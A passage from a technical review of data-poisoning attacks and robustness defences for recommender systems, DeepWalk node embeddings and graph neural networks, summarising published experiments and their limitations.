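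q = (1 − s/(n + 1)) × (1 − s/(n + 2)) × … × (1 − s/(n + e)).

Models with no fake users in their sample vote as they did before the attack. At worst, all the others vote for the attacker's item. If the leading item had a share a of the votes and the attacker's item a share b, the leading item stays ahead as long as qa > qb + (1 − q), or

a − b > (1 − q)/q.

For example, there might be 1,000 genuine users, with 60% of the votes going to the leading item and 40% to a rival. If each model trains on 10 users, the recommendation is safe from up to 18 fake users, whatever ratings they give. If each model trains on 100 users, it is safe from at most one, because far more of the models have a fake user in their sample.

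Training each model on a smaller sample of users strengthens the guarantee but makes the recommendations worse. On Gowalla, an attack of the size Zhang and colleagues tested would add about 299 fake users. Even if every model voted for the same item, this simple argument would give a guarantee only if each model trained on at most 69 of the 29,858 users.

PORE's guarantee is also designed for attacks that degrade recommendations in general, whereas a promotion attack only has to get one item into a user's list. If the proof ensures that nine of a user's ten recommendations survive, the target item can still take the tenth place, so keeping it out would require a guarantee for all ten.

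APR, PamaCF and VAT provide no such guarantee for any number of fake users. But they train on all the data and usually improve accuracy, so they are a reasonable choice for a platform that expects ordinary attacks and can monitor the results.

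## Protection against added and removed links

Attacks on a network usually add false links or remove real ones. Adversarially trained DeepWalk limits how far each node's vector can move, but a change to a link can't be limited this way because the link either exists or it doesn't. Changing one link also alters many random walks, and therefore many vectors.

### One false link

Suppose a network consists of two separate triangles, A–B–C and D–E–F, and an attacker adds a false link between C and D. The table shows the expected number of visits in a two-step random walk before and after the attack.

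| Walk | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From C to D | 0 | 0.33 |
| From A to D | 0 | 0.17 |
| From C to E | 0 | 0.11 |
| From C to A | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| From A to B | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| From A to C | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The false link changes this number for 18 of the 30 ordered pairs of different nodes. Even A and B become less closely connected, although the attacker added no link to either, because some walks that used to return from C now leave through D. A three-step walk from A can also reach E or F. Retraining DeepWalk moves the vectors of C and D closer together and shifts their neighbours' vectors too.

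A false link adds new pairs to the list of training pairs, and the model learns to give them high scores. Moving C's vector by ε changes only the scores of pairs that contain C and leaves the list the same. Adversarial training moves every vector in a batch, so the total disturbance may be just as large, but the model still learns from the same true pairs.

### Estimating the damage without retraining

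Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, worked out which link changes would harm DeepWalk most. Their attacker tries to maximise the loss after the model has trained on the altered network. Retraining for every possible change would take far too long, and one can't compute a gradient through the random sampling of walks.

They avoid both problems by treating DeepWalk as matrix factorisation. Each entry of the matrix depends on how easily walks get from one node to another. Factorising it into vectors with K entries keeps the K strongest patterns in the matrix and discards the rest. The strength of a pattern is its singular value σ, and the loss is

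√(σ²_{K+1} + σ²_{K+2} + …),

which adds up only the discarded patterns. Suppose the singular values are 5, 3, 2 and 1, and each vector has two entries. The loss is √(2² + 1²) = 2.24. If a changed link turned the last two values into 2.5 and 1.5, the loss would rise to 2.92. This calculation needs neither random walks nor vectors.

To estimate how a changed link affects the singular values, Bojchevski and Günnemann use the eigenvalues of the random-walk matrix, which they can update approximately without recomputing them. In the example with two triangles, one eigenvalue reflects how completely the network splits into two groups. It is 1 while the triangles are separate. Adding the false link lowers it to 0.80, but the approximation gives 0.67. One link is a big change in a six-node network. On Cora, the errors were several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues.

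Across 20,000 possible changes to Cora, the estimated loss correlated with the true loss at 0.90, compared with only 0.11 for a rival estimate based on gradients. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so the fast gradient method works reasonably well for small shifts of vectors. Adding or removing a link is a change of a whole unit, for which the same approximation can be badly wrong.

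### Damage to classification and link prediction

Bojchevski and Günnemann assume that the attacker knows the whole network and the learning method. In each test they changed the links, retrained the embeddings and measured the result.

On PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs and 16,714 links, an attack that added 6% more links reduced classification performance by over 23%. Removing links did less harm there. The attack also worked, though less well, when half the nodes were off limits to the attacker.

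An attacker may not know which embedding method the target uses, so Bojchevski and Günnemann tested whether an attack designed for one method also harms others. They removed links chosen to harm DeepWalk and trained other methods on the altered network. The table shows the percentage change in the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy. Node2vec is a variant of DeepWalk with adjustable walks, and spectral embedding uses eigenvectors of the network directly. A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network that combines each node's attributes with its neighbours'.

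| Links removed | DeepWalk, factorised | DeepWalk, negative sampling | Node2vec | Spectral embedding | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 3.1% | −3.6 | −4.0 | −2.0 | −2.1 | −3.3 |
| Cora, 6.3% | −5.2 | −4.7 | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.3 |
| Citeseer, 6.8% | −7.6 | −5.7 | −6.5 | −3.6 | −2.2 |
| Citeseer, 13.6% | −9.7 | −11.5 | −10.2 | −4.6 | −8.6 |

The negative sampling column matters most here because Dai and colleagues added adversarial training to that version of DeepWalk. Removing links by a simple measure of their importance lowered that version's score by only 0.7% to 2.3%. The results for the GCN are less consistent. On Cora, when each method removed 3.1% of the links, the simple method lowered the GCN's score by 6.3%, more than the optimised attack did.

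Attacks on single nodes were more successful. When the attacker could change three more links than the target node had, DeepWalk misclassified 78% of the nodes in Cora on average, compared with 34% when the changes were random. This budget is generous, because a paper with two links could lose both and gain three false ones. Its original category may then no longer be the right answer for a model that uses only links.

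For link prediction, the attacker tried to make chosen pairs of linked nodes look unlinked and unlinked pairs look linked, without adding or removing links between those pairs. Changing about 12.5% of Cora's links reduced performance by almost 10%. *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018) also reports attacks on link prediction that transfer between methods. Its attacks get around retraining in the same way as Li and colleagues' attack on recommenders.

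In *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness*, Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues (2022) tested nine embedding methods against attacks that need no optimisation, such as changing links at random or adding links between nodes that already have many. For classification on Citeseer, adding links did more harm than removing them when the attacker changed up to about 20% of the links. When the attacker changed a much larger share, removing links did more harm, presumably because a network that has lost 90% of its links leaves little to learn from.

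After heavy random changes to a Facebook network, most methods could still reconstruct its original links with an AUC near 1. Node2vec was one of three exceptions, and its AUC fell steadily as the number of false links increased. Mara and colleagues suggest that a false link does extra harm to these methods because it also removes a potentially informative negative example. Adversarially trained DeepWalk also draws negative examples, so it might have the same weakness.

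### The missing test

None of those nine methods uses adversarial training, and there appears to be no published test of adversarially trained DeepWalk on a poisoned network. The closest evidence is the improvement in link prediction that Dai and colleagues found on clean networks. Link prediction tests hide some links before training, which is a little like an attack that removes links at random, but they don't show how well the method withstands false links or removals chosen to do harm.

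Research on adversarial factorisation for link prediction has much the same gap. In *Link prediction by adversarial Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Mahmoodi, Seyedi and colleagues (2023) reconstruct a sparse network from two non-negative matrices. Their method also uses the neighbours two nodes share and a length penalty to limit overfitting. They report better predictions than leading methods on twelve real datasets.

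In their abstract they refer to "potential test adversaries", which suggests perturbations chosen to do harm instead of random noise. They don't specify there how the adversary chooses them. The wording resembles that of Luo, Zhang and Huang (2020), in *Adversarial Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, where an adversary has some control over the perturbed data. (This is the ANMF method that Cai and colleagues compared with their own adversarially trained factorisation.)

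An adversary in the training procedure is still different from a person who has already changed the links. Mahmoodi and colleagues say they aim to generalise from few observed links, and their abstract doesn't mention poisoned networks. *Enhancing link prediction through adversarial training in deep Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* extends the idea to several layers of factorisation, again to reduce overfitting on limited data.

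### False links and the scaled budget

Dai and colleagues multiply the perturbation budget by a factor Φ, which is smaller for closely connected pairs of nodes. The model computes Φ from its training links, so a false link can lower Φ. This possible weakness is inferred from the formula, not from an experiment.

Suppose an attacker adds one false link to a network of 200 triangles, joining node C in one triangle to node D in another. Before the attack, C and D could appear in training only as a random pair, with the full budget. After it, they are a true pair with Φ = 0.21, so each vector's shift in that pair is about a fifth of the full length. The other nodes in C's triangle get Φ = 0.33 when paired with D, although they have no link to it. Genuine links have Φ between 0 and 0.06. The false link therefore gets more perturbation than genuine links, but far less than it would with a uniform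 budget.

It's harder to tell whether this helps the attacker or the defender. By Dai and colleagues' reasoning, a smaller budget protects the false link from noise that might have weakened it, but the gradient suggests the opposite. The multiplier 1 − σ(s) controls how hard training pulls a pair together. In the earlier example of a true pair with a score of 3, a uniform budget raises this multiplier from 0.05 to 0.50, while Φ = 0.2 raises it only to 0.09. A larger perturbation could therefore make training pull the falsely linked pair together harder.

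In both arguments, C and D count as a genuine pair because the training method cannot detect that they aren't. Training DeepWalk on the same poisoned networks with scaled and uniform budgets would show which effect is stronger.

### Training on changed links

Graph neural networks (GNNs), such as the GCN in the table above, make it much easier to train on altered links. A GNN learns a rule for combining a node's attributes, such as the words in a paper, with those of its neighbours, rather than a separate vector for every node. The links are an input to this rule, so a changed link affects the prediction without retraining.

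In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) perturb the links themselves during training. At each step, an adversary changes links to raise the current model's loss, and the model then updates its parameters on the altered network. This defends against attacks on a trained model, not against poisoning.

If only the total number of changes were limited, the adversary could replace all the links of many papers. On Cora-ML, another version of the citation network, 5% of the links comes to 798 changes, while the average paper has 5.68 links and most have fewer than three. In a small example, a model trained against such an adversary learned to ignore the links almost completely, which made it very robust to changed links but defeated the purpose of using a network. Gosch and colleagues therefore added a limit for each node, usually half the number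 of its links.

They also used a more flexible model called GPRGNN, which first computes a score from each node's own attributes. It then adds the scores of nodes one step away, two steps away and so on, and learns how much weight to give each distance. Suppose a paper's own words score +1 for the right category. It has two genuine neighbours that also score +1, and an attacker adds three false ones that score −1, so the neighbours' average is −0.2. If the model gives the paper's own score a weight of 0.1 and the neighbours' average 0.9, the result is −0.08, and the model gets the category wrong. With equal weights, the result is 0.4, and the model gets it right. Under the limit for each node, the attacker could add only one false neighbour, and the result would be positive with either weighting.

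### Nodes seen during training

Earlier studies of adversarial training for GNNs reported some protection, but Gosch and colleagues found a flaw in the tests. The earlier researchers had trained the models on the complete clean network, including the test nodes and their links but not their categories, then altered that same network and checked whether the predictions changed.

A model can pass this test perfectly by storing the clean network and using it in place of the altered one. Attacks then don't reduce its accuracy, but it offers no protection for a new node, because the stored network doesn't include that node's clean links.

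Real models do something similar without storing the network. The earlier methods used self-training, in which one model predicts the categories of the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on those predictions. Suppose the first model uses the clean links to label a test paper "genetics". The second learns to associate the paper's words with "genetics", so altering the paper's links later makes little difference. Gosch and colleagues found that self-training accounted for most of the reported gain, and that adversarial training without it sometimes made a GCN less robust. When they combined self-training with adversarial training against a very strong adversary, GPRGNN's accuracy on Cora hardly fell however many links they changed.

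They then kept the test nodes out of training and added them afterwards. The next table shows the percentage accuracy on these nodes. In the attacked columns, the number of changed links is 25% of half the total number of links at the test nodes, and the number of changes at each node is also limited.

| Network | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | GPRGNN, clean | GPRGNN, attacked | Adversarially trained GPRGNN, clean | Adversarially trained GPRGNN, attacked |
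|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5 | 48.5 | 83.5 | 57.0 | 83.3 | 74.4 |
| PubMed | 77.4 | 52.8 | 78.8 | 54.0 | 80.5 | 74.7 |
| WikiCS | 74.6 | 35.4 | 72.8 | 49.7 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| Squirrel | 42.0 | 15.8 | 40.0 | 28.4 | 37.8 | 33.8 |

On Cora-ML, the adversarially trained GPRGNN was 25.9 points more accurate under attack than the ordinary GCN. Using the more flexible model accounted for 8.5 of these points and adversarial training for the other 17.4. Accuracy on clean data barely changed on three of the networks and fell by about two points on Squirrel, where linked pages often belong to different categories.

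The choice of model matters because a GCN can't adjust how much it relies on neighbouring nodes in the way GPRGNN can. On Citeseer, adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack from 45.3% to 56.2% for the GCN and from 50.8% to 70.1% for GPRGNN.

Gosch and colleagues also computed guarantees for Citeseer by adding and removing links at random many times and taking the most common prediction. With an adversarially trained GPRGNN, about 69% of nodes were guaranteed to keep a correct prediction after any three links were added, compared with 44% for the ordinary version and under 2% for the GCN. These guarantees hold with high probability. They are measured in the number of links an attacker would have to change, unlike Song and colleagues' certified radius for vectors.

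### Stronger attacks and fairer tests

The accuracies in the table depend on how strong the attack is. The attack follows gradients, which evaluate each link separately, but two changes can have one effect separately and the opposite effect together. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) instead searches over whole sets of changes. Its method keeps the sets that lower accuracy most, combines them and adds random variations. The paper also keeps test nodes out of training, for the reason Gosch and colleagues gave.

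Their attack lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack, averaged over their experiments. This average doesn't apply directly to the adversarially trained models above, but those models' accuracy under the worst possible attack is probably lower than the figures in the table.

Results also depend on which nodes researchers attack. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran over 453,000 experiments with seven attacks and eight defences. They argue that many studies include too few highly connected nodes, which are harder to attack, and so exaggerate how well attacks work. Results also depend heavily on how carefully researchers train the attacked model.

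In their own poisoning tests on Cora, changing a single link per target caused a GCN to misclassify up to 33% of nodes it had previously classified correctly. A simple method without gradients reached 15%. A fifth of the targets were nodes that the model had classified correctly by only a small margin, so some of them might have been misclassified after retraining even without an attack. With a defence called GNNGuard, the highest rate was about 10%.

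Ngo and colleagues use networks in which the test nodes are present during training. For attacks on trained models, this setup has the problem that Gosch and colleagues identified. It is less of a problem for poisoning, because the attacker changes the links before training and the model is never trained on the clean ones.

*Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have applied adversarial training mostly to specific datasets and types of GNN, so the gains may not extend to others.

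### What carries over to DeepWalk

Changing links after DeepWalk has been trained doesn't affect its vectors, so any version would look perfectly robust until it was retrained. A meaningful test has to poison the network before training, as Bojchevski and Günnemann did.

The test nodes have to be present in training, because DeepWalk can't give a vector to a node it hasn't seen. But information from the clean network could still leak into the test through the starting vectors, the factor Φ or the choice of ε. In a fair test, all three would come from the poisoned network.

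In principle, DeepWalk could also train on altered links. Bojchevski and Günnemann's estimates could identify harmful changes, and DeepWalk could generate new random walks on the altered network in each round. Limiting the number of changed links at each node would make sense for the same reason as in a GNN.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) points out that adversarial training on links needs a clean network to start from. If an attacker has already poisoned the network, the method trains the model to keep its predictions stable around the poisoned version, and may even reinforce the attack. Perturbing vectors has the same problem, since the true pairs come from the poisoned links.

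The other problem is that DeepWalk learns from links alone. GPRGNN can give more weight to a paper's words when its links are unreliable, and this probably explains part of GPRGNN's robustness. The large gains for GNNs are therefore not a good guide to what DeepWalk could achieve.
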